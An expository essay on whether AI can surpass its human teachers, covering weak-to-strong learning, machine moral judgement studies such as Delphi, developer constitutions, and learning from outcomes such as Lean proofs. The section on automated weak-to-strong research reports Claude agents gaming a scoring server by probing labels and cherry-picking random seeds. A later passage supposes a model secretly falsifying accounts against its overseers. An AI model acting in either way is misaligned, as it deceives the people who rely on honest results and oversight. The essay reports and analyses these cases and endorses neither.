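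Later studies of weak-to-strong learning suggest that some apparent progress on preferences is specific to one group of raters. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on a weaker model's labels for one collection of preferences. They then tested the reward models on other collections meant to measure the same quality, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, but with different prompts and raters.

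In one case, a student recovered 1,537.5 per cent of the gap between its weak teacher and the ceiling on the dataset it had trained on. The percentage can be this large when the teacher is almost as good as the ceiling. If the teacher scores 80.0, the ceiling is 80.1 and the student scores 81.5, the student has gained 1.5 points against a gap of 0.1, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 1,500 per cent. On another dataset about harmlessness, the same student did slightly worse than its weak teacher.

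Le and colleagues got better results by penalising the student when its internal representations drifted too far from those it had before training. This method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. But one student trained this way still did worse than its teacher on another helpfulness dataset. A student can therefore appear to have learned what helpfulness is when it has partly learned how one group of raters labelled it.

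In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested reward models on requests where users want different things. Most earlier tests had assumed one universal preference. The best of 24 current reward models picked the right reply only 49.27 per cent of the time. Whether a student has passed its teachers can depend on which user's preferences are used to judge it.

### AI agents search for better methods

By 2026, AI agents could search for better methods than the ones people had devised in 2023. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy could propose ideas, write code, train models and read what the others had found. The teacher model had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. The main task was to predict preferences between chatbot replies.

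Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days, for about $18,000. One of their methods checked whether the teacher had given the same label to training examples that the student represented similarly. It then trained the student only on the half of the examples that scored best on this and a few related measures. This recovered 0.75 of the gap. The researchers call the idea "alien", but they could still understand it and the agents' other proposals.

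Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports that the best method also worked on new tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best reached 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, it gained half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They tried only one simple way of adapting the method, so this is weak evidence that the methods fail on large models.

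The agents could search so quickly because a server held the correct labels and scored every attempt, but they also exploited it. An agent could work out a correct label by changing one answer in its submission and seeing whether the score rose. Others tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. In mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the teacher. Anthropic disqualified the attempts it caught, and writes that it chose this problem because it has a single objective measure of success, which most AI safety problems lack.

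Anthropic also suggests that running many inexpensive experiments may make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are likely to work. This taste differs from taste in melodies because researchers eventually learn from results whose hunches were right. In a follow-up from August 2026, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public tests for failures such as deception and flattery, but somebody still had to write those tests and decide what counted as flattery.

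### Learning without a teacher's labels

If human labels are unreliable, developers could try leaving them out. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a model label the training examples itself, and look for the set of labels that fits together best. Their method scores a set of labels by

U = α × Σ log P(label | all the other labels) − contradictions

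where α sets how much the first part counts. The probabilities come from a language model that has learned to predict text but has had no further training. If it gives each of three labels a probability of 0.9 when it sees the other two, the logarithms add up to about −0.32. With probabilities of 0.6 they add up to about −1.53, so the method prefers the first set. The second part of the formula penalises contradictions, such as calling reply A better than reply B and also B better than A. Without this rule, the method could get a high score on some tasks by giving every example the same label.

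No computer could try every combination of thousands of labels, so the method starts with about eight random ones and adds or changes one at a time, fixing any contradictions as it goes. It keeps a change that raises the score, and occasionally one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck. On one task it worked fairly well even when all the starting labels were wrong. Finally, the model trains on the labels it has produced.

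| Task | Accuracy with the model's own labels | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% with correct labels |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% with correct labels |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% with labels from human raters |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% with correct labels, and about 60% for people doing the task |

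Identifying bloggers' gender from their posts is the clearest case of a model that outperformed people without using human labels. The model presumably picked up statistical differences in how men and women write that the five people who tried the task could not use. The bloggers had stated their gender, so the researchers could check the answers without relying on anyone's opinion.

Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply is closer to a judgement of value. In this task, the human training labels came from one rater per example, while the test measured agreement with the majority of four raters. The model agreed with the majority more often when trained on its own labels than when trained on the single raters' labels. This is a success at predicting human verdicts, and as with the eleven judges, some of the advantage probably came from avoiding individual raters' noise.

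Wen and colleagues also used the method, without human labels, to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it did about as well as an assistant trained on high-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. The scores came from a reward model that Anthropic uses for its products, so they measure how well each assistant met Anthropic's existing standard.

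The method failed on a task the researchers designed to defeat it. They imagined a person who likes any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. Its answers matched this person's preferences no better than chance. The method can bring out only ideas that the model already connects with the question, and nothing in human writing suggests that a good poem must mention the sun.

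This failure also shows how much the method depends on people. Suppose the model has to label the claims "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "lying is more harmless than honesty". It would be consistent to call either one true and the other false. The model chooses the usual answer because it learned what "harmless" means from human writing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues more generally that the search for consistent answers uses no human labels, but the complete process still depends on the human-written text from which the model first learned.

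If a model had its own standard for poems, the search might find that instead. But consistent labels that people disagreed with could also mean that the model had settled on an irrelevant feature, such as length. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods of this kind on harder data. In some tests another feature was more prominent than truth, and in others some questions had no well-defined answer. No method did reliably well on any of the challenges. Questions of taste are likely to present both difficulties.

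### Who holds the answer key

In each experiment, the researchers could say that the student was ahead because they had better answers than the teacher's.

| Study | Source of the training answers | What the researchers checked them against |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Chess players below a rating limit | Results of games against Stockfish |
| Abreu and colleagues | Simulated experts | The full list of invented facts |
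| Burns and colleagues, on preferences | A small model | Human preferences |
| Wen and colleagues, on helpfulness | The model itself | The majority of four raters |
| Wen and colleagues, on blog posts | The model itself | What the writers said about themselves |

Researchers can check whether a student model outperforms its teacher on chess and blog posts without relying on anyone's judgement of quality. The check for preferences consists of human judgements, so no student can outperform the people who supplied them. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that nobody will have correct answers to test with for tasks that people cannot evaluate.

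A student could be better than its teachers without anyone being able to show it. The student taught by the lawyer and the cryptographer would have been just as able if nobody had tested it. The lack of an answer key for beauty therefore doesn't prove that no model has surpassed human judgement of it, but success in chess or mathematics is not enough to show that one has.

An answer key of sorts is possible for idealised judgement. Burns and colleagues mention a proposal called "sandwiching", which uses people of different ability in place of weak and strong models. The company with the melody system could try this with the test described earlier, in which listeners score the tunes again after ten careful hearings. Suppose the first scores agree with the later ones about which tune is better in 60 per cent of pairs. A model trained on the later scores agrees with them in 80 per cent, and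 a second model, trained only on the first scores, in 68 per cent. The second model's PGR would be 8/20, or 0.4. Researchers could do something similar with moral questions by asking people again after they had heard from everyone a decision affects.

A PGR of 0.4 would show that the student had moved beyond its teachers' first impressions, if we accept that the later scores are better. But no such test could show progress in a system whose standard people would never come to share, because people would write the answer key, and any answer that differed from theirs would be scored as wrong.

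## Machine moral judgement, 2021 to 2026

People usually decide the correct answers in tests of moral judgement too. In the best-known studies, a machine does well if it gives the same verdict as a crowd, or if readers prefer its advice to a person's. A machine could therefore score highly while making every moral mistake that most people make.

### Delphi

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Delphi in October 2021. A user types in a short description of an action, and Delphi returns a verdict. The verdict on "killing a bear" is "it's wrong". It changes to okay if the purpose is to save a child, but not if the purpose is to please a child. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the public demonstration attracted more than four million queries.

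Delphi began as a language model with 11 billion parameters, already trained on common-sense questions. The researchers then trained it on 1.7 million moral judgements, which they called the Commonsense Norm Bank. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, that most of the judgements came from educated white crowdworkers in the United States.

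On examples it had not trained on, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' judgements 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 79.5 per cent for GPT-4. The comparison favours Delphi because it had learned the collection's conventions as well as its morality. GPT-3 scored 60.2 per cent with no examples but 82.8 per cent when its instructions included some, so part of Delphi's lead over GPT-4 probably came from knowing the conventions. We can't tell from these figures whether Delphi predicted the crowd better than an individual person would have.

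Visitors to the website soon found bad verdicts. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children as acceptable, and as wasteful only at $15 billion. People also found it fairly easy to get racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers, and within days the website had a disclaimer.

To measure Delphi's biases, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3 per cent of them, most often when they concerned poor people or people from regions in conflict. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", it disagreed with only 0.2 per cent. They conclude that Delphi had learned people's aspirations as well as their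 prejudices. Some of the original disagreements may have been accurate, since governments do not always respect these rights. A system that learns from human writing can pick up both what people do and what they think they should do, so it can use human standards to criticise human conduct.

To avoid relying on the crowd alone, the researchers followed the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that ethics has to work "from both ends", sometimes changing a principle to fit common moral sense and sometimes rejecting a common belief because it conflicts with justice. They added ten moral rules to Delphi, such as "do not kill". For each query, a program collected Delphi's verdicts on the whole action, its parts and some paraphrases of it, as well as the rules' verdicts. It then looked for the answer that left the fewest logical conflicts among them. For "mass genocide for greater good", the program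 overrode Delphi's approval of achieving a greater good, along with other inconsistent verdicts, and gave a negative answer.

This combined system did 3.7 per cent better on difficult queries from the public demonstration but 2 per cent worse on the Norm Bank. Some of that loss was probably ordinary error, but some may have come from the system correcting mistakes in the crowd's answers.

### The objection to averaging

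In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), Talat, Blix and colleagues object to the whole approach. They recall a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess was very close. They argue that morality has no equivalent to the ox's weight, which anyone can check. A system that turns common opinion into verdicts treats the average view as correct. In parts of Europe, most people hold hostile views of Roma, and a model trained on their judgements could learn those views.

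Jiang and colleagues had described Delphi as a descriptive system, meaning that its answers reflect what people think without claiming that they are right. Talat and colleagues reply that answering "it's wrong" about a new case amounts to telling people what to do, whatever Delphi's makers intended. They also point out that some of its verdicts are not moral ones, such as the verdict that it is bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy, which is unwise rather than immoral.

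Talat and colleagues accept that the majority can be wrong, and they call discrimination against Roma unethical even where most people accept it. They think that societies improve their ethics through debate and dissent, and that Delphi could not take part because it had no agency and nobody could hold it to account. Delphi returned a short verdict and could not defend it. Current language models can give reasons and answer objections, so the complaint about debate fits them less well, though the complaint about accountability still applies.

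### Advice that readers prefer

Later studies asked people to compare a model's moral reasoning with a person's. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), American adults read ten pairs of answers about whether and why certain actions were wrong. University students wrote one answer in each pair, and GPT-4 wrote the other. The Psychologist reports that participants, who did not know the source of each answer, tended to rate GPT-4's as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes this to the answers' writing style.

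Danica Dillion and colleagues published a harder test in 2025. First, 501 people rated explanations of moral judgements written by a GPT model and by ordinary Americans. Then 900 people rated advice from GPT-4o and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on 50 dilemmas from his *New York Times* column, "The Ethicist". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that people rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's. Ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

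Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch note in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026) that GPT-4o may have been trained on some of these columns. Their own study used 20 dilemmas published after the GPT-4 version they tested was released. They also gave the model one of Appiah's replies as a style example, to make readers less likely to choose by style alone. They surveyed 100 people recruited online, 69 business students, and a panel of academics and clergy, 17 of whom responded.

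Readers who scored each piece of advice separately found the two sources about equally useful. Readers who had to choose between them picked GPT-4's advice 57 per cent of the time. Online participants picked it in 59.6 per cent of cases, experts in 55.5 per cent and business students in 51.3 per cent, but only the online participants' result was clearly different from an even split. Only 11 experts made the choice, so the study provides little evidence about whether experts prefer GPT-4's advice.

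A further 642 people took part in the main experiment, each seeing five dilemmas.

| What participants saw | Choices in favour of the human expert |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 72.6% |
| The dilemma and both pieces of advice, with their sources | 53.2% |
| The dilemma and both pieces of advice, without their sources | 46.3% |

Reading the advice seems to have removed much of people's reluctance to take it from a machine. However, participants who saw only the dilemma said which adviser they would prefer, while those who read the advice said which advice was more useful. A person could find a machine's advice useful and still want to discuss a dying parent with a human.

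Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two models in the now very old GPT-3.5 family. Another 153 people then guessed whether a person or a machine had written each answer, and said whether they agreed with it. They identified the source correctly 64 per cent of the time for one model and 71 per cent for the other. In dilemmas that involve harming somebody directly, such as pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley, they agreed more with the machines' answers than with the people's. But they agreed less with answers they believed came from a machine, whether or not that belief was correct. Readers apparently often assumed that an answer they liked came from a person, much as people did with pictures and poems.

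None of these studies could check which advice was correct. Dillion and colleagues asked readers how correct the advice was, but their answers are still opinions. Scientific American quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus as saying such investigations need to be taken "with a grain of salt".

A model can also win agreement by siding with the majority. Suppose 70 per cent of people think it wrong to push the man off the bridge and 30 per cent think it right. A reader and an adviser chosen at random will agree 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but a model that always calls it wrong will agree with a random reader 70 per cent of the time. On average, readers will therefore agree with the model more often than with another person, even if the majority is mistaken. Something similar may have happened in Garcia and colleagues' study, where the newer model was less willing than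 people to endorse harming one person to save several in the direct cases.

The computer scientist Thilo Hagendorff draws the stronger conclusion that language models have "a superhuman ability to evaluate moral situations", because no person can learn from so many books and experiences (quoted by Falk in *Should we take moral advice from AIs?*). Wide reading could well help a model notice who an action affects or how similar cases turned out, so the model might give better advice than most people on many ordinary problems. But wide reading does not by itself remove a prejudice that most of the books share.

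### The cut-off test

Talat and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill's remark that a belief almost nobody in one age can escape may seem absurd to the next. This suggests a better test of whether a machine can move beyond the morality of the people whose writing it learned from. Researchers could train a model only on text written before a certain date, then ask it about moral questions on which most people later changed their minds. If a model trained on text up to 1800 concluded that slavery was wrong, it would have reached a later generation's view despite learning from many writers who disagreed.

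This would still use human opinion as the answer key, but it would be opinion that the model could not have copied. To interpret the result, researchers would have to deal with several difficulties:

- **Some people already held the later view.** Quakers and many enslaved people condemned slavery well before 1800. A model that agreed with them might only have selected a minority opinion from its training text. It would still have selected the right one, but it would not have discovered anything.
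- **Modern text can leak in.** A later preface to an old book could give away the answer, and so could the examples that researchers use to teach the model to hold a conversation.
- **People can choose the questions with hindsight.** If researchers ask only about slavery and votes for women, a model that condemns every custom of its time will look wise.
- **Later opinion may be worse.** Support for eugenics grew in the early twentieth century, and many American states passed laws that allowed doctors to sterilise people without their consent. Most people now regard these laws as a terrible injustice.

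Researchers could turn the last difficulty into a control by training a model on text up to 1890 and asking it about votes for women and compulsory sterilisation. A model that forecasts opinion well should predict growing support for both, while one with good moral judgement should favour votes for women and oppose compulsory sterilisation. Researchers would also need to ask "Is this right?" separately from "What will people think of this in 1920?", because a model could predict a change in opinion without judging it to be right.

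The developers of ProgressGym, a 2024 project, used texts from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century to train 18 language models that represent the values of different centuries. They also set tasks for AI training methods, one of which is to predict how values will change next. The target in this task is the recorded direction of change, so a method that correctly predicted the rise of eugenics would deserve a good score. The historical models were also built from Llama 3, a modern language model that had already learned about abolition and women's suffrage. If one of them expressed an enlightened view, we could not tell whether the view came from the old texts.

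Models trained from scratch on old text avoid most of this problem. In late 2025, researchers in Zurich and Cologne described Ranke-4B, a family of four-billion-parameter models with different cut-off dates, the earliest in 1913. The researchers built the models to help historians explore how people of the time wrote and thought, and warned that the models would reproduce the racism and misogyny in their sources. We would expect this if learning from a period's writing tied a model to that period's values. But these models are small and were meant to reflect their period, so their prejudices are weak evidence about what a more capable model could work out by reasoning. Neither project provides a clear case of a model that reached a later moral view by itself.

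### What developers want a model to do

Developers have to decide how a model should behave if its moral judgement becomes better than theirs, even though they may not be able to tell when that happens. Anthropic addresses this in the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. The company writes that it does not want Claude's ethics to be limited by Anthropic's own mistakes or by those of Claude's time and place. If Claude comes to see further than people do, Anthropic hopes it will use legitimate dialogue and argument to help them see further too.

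Anthropic is much more cautious about what Claude should do with such a conclusion. It wants Claude to keep a strong default of conventional, expected behaviour. If Claude's reasoning leads to a serious conflict with basic values that most people share, Claude should take this as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong, however convincing it seems. Claude may object openly and refuse to help with something it considers wrong, but it should not deceive or sabotage the people responsible for overseeing it. For now, Anthropic gives this restriction priority over Claude's wider ethical judgement.

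Suppose a model had worked under these rules in 1800 and concluded that slavery was wrong. It could have argued for abolition and refused to keep a slave-owner's accounts, but it could not have secretly falsified them to help people escape. If the model was right, the restriction would have had terrible consequences. But the same restriction would stop a model from secretly acting on a monstrous conclusion it had reached through bad reasoning. Until someone can reliably tell these cases apart, developers have to choose one rule for both.

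OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, gives less room to a model's own ethics. In its 2025 versions, a model follows a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules come first, then instructions from businesses that build on the model, then those from users. The model should not pursue its own goals or appoint itself an enforcer of morality. OpenAI wants it to consider the benefit to humanity when interpreting the rules, but not to act on its own initiative to benefit humanity.

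In practice, both companies want a model to leave the decision to people when it disagrees with them. They differ about where better values might come from. Anthropic expects that a model might one day have moral insight to offer, while OpenAI wants people to set the purposes of a model's work. Some scholars want even advisory systems to avoid acting as authorities. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (2026) describes their view that such systems should help users question their own assumptions, because moral values change with experience and culture.

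### The evolutionary case against human values

All of these approaches start from human values. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss a reason to doubt that human values are a good starting point. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have good grounds for it, because the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true.

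Evolutionary debunking arguments treat natural selection as the pill:

1. Natural selection strongly influenced what people value.
2. It favoured values that helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, whether or not they were true.
3. So people's values are unjustified, unless they have some other support.

Some versions of the argument apply to all moral values, and others only to particular ones. Philosophers have used the narrower versions against selfishness, the desire for retribution, and the belief that human beings matter more than other animals. These versions are more useful for a machine that learns from people, because it could use the origins of some human judgements to identify them as probable errors without a list of correct answers. For example, a model could give less weight to people's dismissal of outsiders' suffering because that attitude would have helped competing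 groups to survive. It would then be using human knowledge about evolution to correct human values, as Delphi's designers used rules to correct the crowd's judgements.

The global version could leave the machine with nothing to learn. If all human values are unjustified, people have no sound basis for choosing a target. Telling the machine to follow "the true morality" does not avoid this problem, because choosing that instruction is itself a value judgement.

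Moral realists, who think that moral facts do not depend on anyone's attitudes, have several replies. One is that the argument proves too much, since it might discredit many other beliefs that evolution influenced. Another is that it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up most of what we believe. Realists can also try to explain why evolved values would be roughly right. If survival is generally good, and evolution made people value it, then evolution pushed them towards a truth without aiming at it. But this explanation works only if we assume that survival is good, and the debunker has asked why we should trust that judgement.

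Constructivists reply that moral facts depend on people's attitudes, usually on those that would remain after suitable reflection. Morality would then be like etiquette, which evolution could not have misled us about entirely, because if our attitudes had been different, good manners would have been different too. On this view, human judgement is the right starting point for a machine, and the machine can improve on it only by reflecting better than people do. This resembles Yudkowsky's proposal to extrapolate what people want.

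Dale and Saad argue that constructivism offers less protection against evolutionary debunking than it seems to. Constructivists claim that morality depends on our attitudes, but they don't take the truth of that claim to depend on our attitudes, so a debunker can ask whether evolution misled us about it as well. Reflection may also remove evolved values. A person may believe that wasting food is always wrong, but give up the belief on learning how it evolved. If her reflective judgement determines what is right, the evolutionary evidence counts against her present belief even on the constructivist view.

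A machine could also apply these arguments in ways its developers did not intend. Dale and Saad imagine training an AI to accept the case against favouring one's own species. The AI might then reject other attitudes with a similar origin, including the special importance people give to friends and family. Most people would call this a mistake, but some philosophers who believe in strict impartiality might call it progress. Keeping such arguments from a capable AI is unlikely to work, because it could find them on the internet or work them out from other facts. If it first encountered them after training, its values could change when nobody was checking.

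The same reasoning applies to the machine's values, however. If a model's training rewarded answers that people liked, it would have produced the model's moral views whether or not those views were true. When a model and people disagree about the importance of friendship, people can point to evolution's influence on humans and the developers' influence on the model. To decide which view is better, they would have to examine the reasons for each.

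### Whether anyone could tell

The RadicalxChange essay discussed earlier argues that nobody could ever be confident that a machine judges values better than people do. It contrasts this with chess, where players can trust an engine because they can see who wins.

A realist can object that this standard is too strict. People are reasonably confident that abolishing slavery was an improvement, although no instrument measured it. They examined arguments, listened to the people affected and noticed inconsistencies in their own beliefs, and they could examine a machine's arguments in the same way. A constructivist can reply that if the right view is the one people would reach after suitable reflection, a machine can set out the steps for people to try and see what they conclude. They might make mistakes, but they have no better guarantee when they learn from a wise friend. Both replies depend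 on people being able to follow the machine's reasoning, so they give much less support to a machine whose conclusions rest on considerations that nobody can understand.

The essay argues that people may not be able to settle the question by trying such a system. Thinking about what is right takes effort, so people may defer to a machine that predicts their views well, and their views may then move towards its answers. Suppose a model agrees with people on 80 per cent of moral questions in one year and 95 per cent ten years later. The model may have learned from people, or its answers may have persuaded them, for good reasons or bad. Agreement could rise this much even if the model had not changed. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need people who had thought about the questions without the model's help, and such people will be harder to find if most people come to ask a model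 for advice.

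## Learning from outcomes instead of human answers, 2025 to 2026

If people's moral views drift towards a model's answers, their approval becomes weaker evidence that the answers are good. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) want AI systems to depend less on human approval in general. Silver led the team that built AlphaGo, and Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning. They argue that a system that learns from a person's opinion of its work cannot discover anything that person undervalues, but one that learns from results can.

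### Rewards from experience

An expert who scores a cake recipe on paper is guessing how the cake will taste, which Silver and Sutton call "prejudgement". If the expert underrates a good recipe, the system gets a low reward for it and learns to avoid it, which usually limits how good the system can become. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which come from what happens after the system acts, such as somebody eating the cake and reporting whether it was tasty.

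Grounded rewards can remove errors that experts share. Suppose a fitness assistant can recommend long runs or short sprints. Coaches score the runs 8 out of 10 and the sprints 5, but over three months the sprints lower people's resting heart rate by six beats a minute and the runs by two. An assistant that learns from the coaches' scores will recommend runs, however many coaches the company asks, while one that learns from heart rates will recommend sprints.

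Silver and Sutton point out that a system trained on human answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on answers from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People moved past these ideas by testing them against the world. Without such tests, they write, a system becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

A single measurement is a crude goal, so Silver and Sutton propose letting users guide the choice of reward. If a user asked to get fitter, a neural network would combine measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps into one reward. For example, the reward might be h + ws, where h is the fall in resting heart rate, s is the change in hours of sleep, and w is the weight on sleep. The system would adjust weights such as w over time, using the user's reports of satisfaction.

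| Plan | Fall in heart rate (h) | Change in sleep (s) | Reward if w = 1 | Reward if w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard training before dawn | 4 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Moderate training after work | 2 | +0.5 | 2.5 | 3 |

The assistant starts with a weight of 1 and recommends training before dawn. When the user complains of exhaustion, the network raises the weight to 2, and the assistant switches to the other plan. A little human feedback can thus direct a lot of independent learning. But what the measurements are used for now depends on the user's opinion, and an assistant could raise reported satisfaction by flattering the user, which would be another case of over-optimisation. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that their method offers "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

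Grounded rewards help less with taste than with fitness. In the melody system, listeners hear each tune before they score it, so their scores are like the report of the person who ate the cake. Only the scorer program judges a tune before anyone hears it. The company could also reward tunes that people still play a year later, which would correct for first impressions that fade. But familiarity could distort that measure too, and the measure would still depend on what listeners come to like.

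### Proof checkers as judges

AlphaZero learned from the outcomes of games it played against itself, and proof checkers provide outcomes to learn from in mathematics. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, people or machines write statements and proofs precisely enough for a program to check whether every step follows from the axioms and earlier theorems. A system can try thousands of proofs and earn a reward only when the checker accepts one, without needing a mathematician to approve the argument.

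Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned in this way. Silver and Sutton report that it started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

By 2026, AI developers were testing their models on problems that nobody had solved. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI expanded this work after scores on its existing mathematics benchmarks stopped being informative. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unnamed internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, roughly as much computation as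 three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

| OpenAI's October 2026 release | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems it gave the model | About 4,000 |
| Problems on which it published results | 372 |
| Problems it claims the model fully solved | 63% of the 372, or about 234 |
| Problems on which it claims only special cases | 27% of the 372, or about 100 |
| Manuscripts left after three withdrawals | 719 |

Much of this work still needs checking. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 per cent of the manuscripts have a complete Lean proof. *‘Pure insanity’* (Signal Desk, 2026) gives the count as 300 of 719, while *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports such proofs for only 127 of the 372 problems. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The withdrawn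 manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026).

Without a formal proof, mathematicians have to check the argument themselves. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research problems from the First Proof challenge. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after hearing from experts, the company thought at least five of the answers were likely to be correct, but that one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong.

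A Lean proof can also establish the wrong statement. Suppose somebody translates a conjecture about large numbers into Lean and accidentally restricts it to numbers that are both greater than 10 and less than 5. No such numbers exist, so any claim about all of them is true, and Lean will accept a trivial proof. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems.

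The best-known result in the release seems less exposed to this problem. It concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The unproved Riemann hypothesis places all the important zeros at a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof that none has a real part above 7/8. Ignoring small factors, that would put the number of primes below 10^16 within about 10^14 of the predicted number, whereas the full hypothesis would put it within about 10^8. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement is only nine lines long and uses the standard Lean definition of the zeta function.

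They also quote the mathematician Calegari, who says that no one had imagined proving such a strong result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Experts scoring research plans in advance would probably have marked this one down, as Silver and Sutton's argument predicts. The ideas may be less surprising than the result, since the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

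OpenAI does not explain in its announcement how it trained the model. The release therefore shows what a proof checker can do when checking finished work, but is only indirect evidence about learning from a checker's results.

### Which theorems are worth having

A proof checker accepts a proof that 48,611 + 5 = 48,616 as readily as a proof about the zeta function. If a system earned the same reward for every new theorem, it could produce trivial sums forever. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out that a Lean proof cannot establish whether a result is new or important.

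In the October release, people made most of these decisions. Mathematicians had already described the problems as open, and OpenAI chose which ones to pose and prompted the model to resolve them. AI also helped rank the problems. Leech and colleagues report that the apparent proofs cover 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, on a list that reflects AI models' judgements of importance. Presumably the models learned these judgements from mathematicians' writing.

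In the 1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics by working on whichever task it rated most interesting. It arrived at the concept of prime numbers without being given it. But the ratings relied on rules of thumb that Lenat had written, and AM stopped producing worthwhile ideas when it moved far from the concepts those rules suited.

A developer could instead train a model to predict which papers other researchers will cite. Citations are a kind of outcome, but they reflect what researchers pay attention to. Biologists largely ignored Gregor Mendel's 1866 paper on heredity in peas until 1900, so a model trained on citations in 1890 would have been unlikely to recommend it.

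A system can learn from a proof checker's results which methods tend to work, and it might become better than any mathematician at guessing which will. But those results don't show which problems deserve the effort. Schmidhuber's measure of interest would let a system choose for itself, by rewarding it for finding shorter descriptions of what it observes. It might then spend years on patterns that nobody else cares about, though, and it would need another standard to tell whether that was a mistake.

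Willison (2026) cites the mathematician Terence Tao's vision of "big mathematics", in which people keep the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work. Many mathematicians fear a different result. After OpenAI claimed in September to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids, 28 Fields Medal winners published an open letter. They warned, Hindustan Times reports, that using open problems as tests for AI could close lines of inquiry too early, without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have signed the letter.

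### From answers to aims

The medallists' complaint illustrates the main reply to Silver and Sutton. A system that learns from results no longer depends on human answers, but people still choose which results count and how to measure them. OpenAI could count solved problems, whereas the medallists cared about understanding, which is much harder to measure.

Learning from results could correct many judgements that look moral. Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with little or no pain relief, partly because many doctors believed that babies barely felt pain. Researchers measured stress hormones and complications, and found that babies did better with proper anaesthesia. A system trained on doctors' opinions in 1975 would probably have approved of the old practice, while one that learned from babies' recovery could have discovered the harm. Doctors already wanted babies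 to recover, so the measurements corrected their beliefs about how to achieve that.

Results cannot settle a disagreement about aims in the same way. Suppose a donated kidney would give a patient of 25 another 30 years of life, and a patient of 60, who has waited much longer, 12. A system rewarded for maximising years of life will choose the younger patient, while one rewarded for respecting the waiting list will choose the older. Later measurements can show whether the estimates of 30 and 12 years were right, but not which reward the hospital should have used.

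People sometimes change their aims when they see the results. Many mathematicians probably had little reason to separate solving a problem from understanding it while people did both together, but machine proofs have made them say which they value more. Silver and Sutton's proposal allows for such changes, since users can object and the reward can change. The system's aims would then improve only as far as people noticed flaws in those aims, unless the system acquired aims that nobody had given it.

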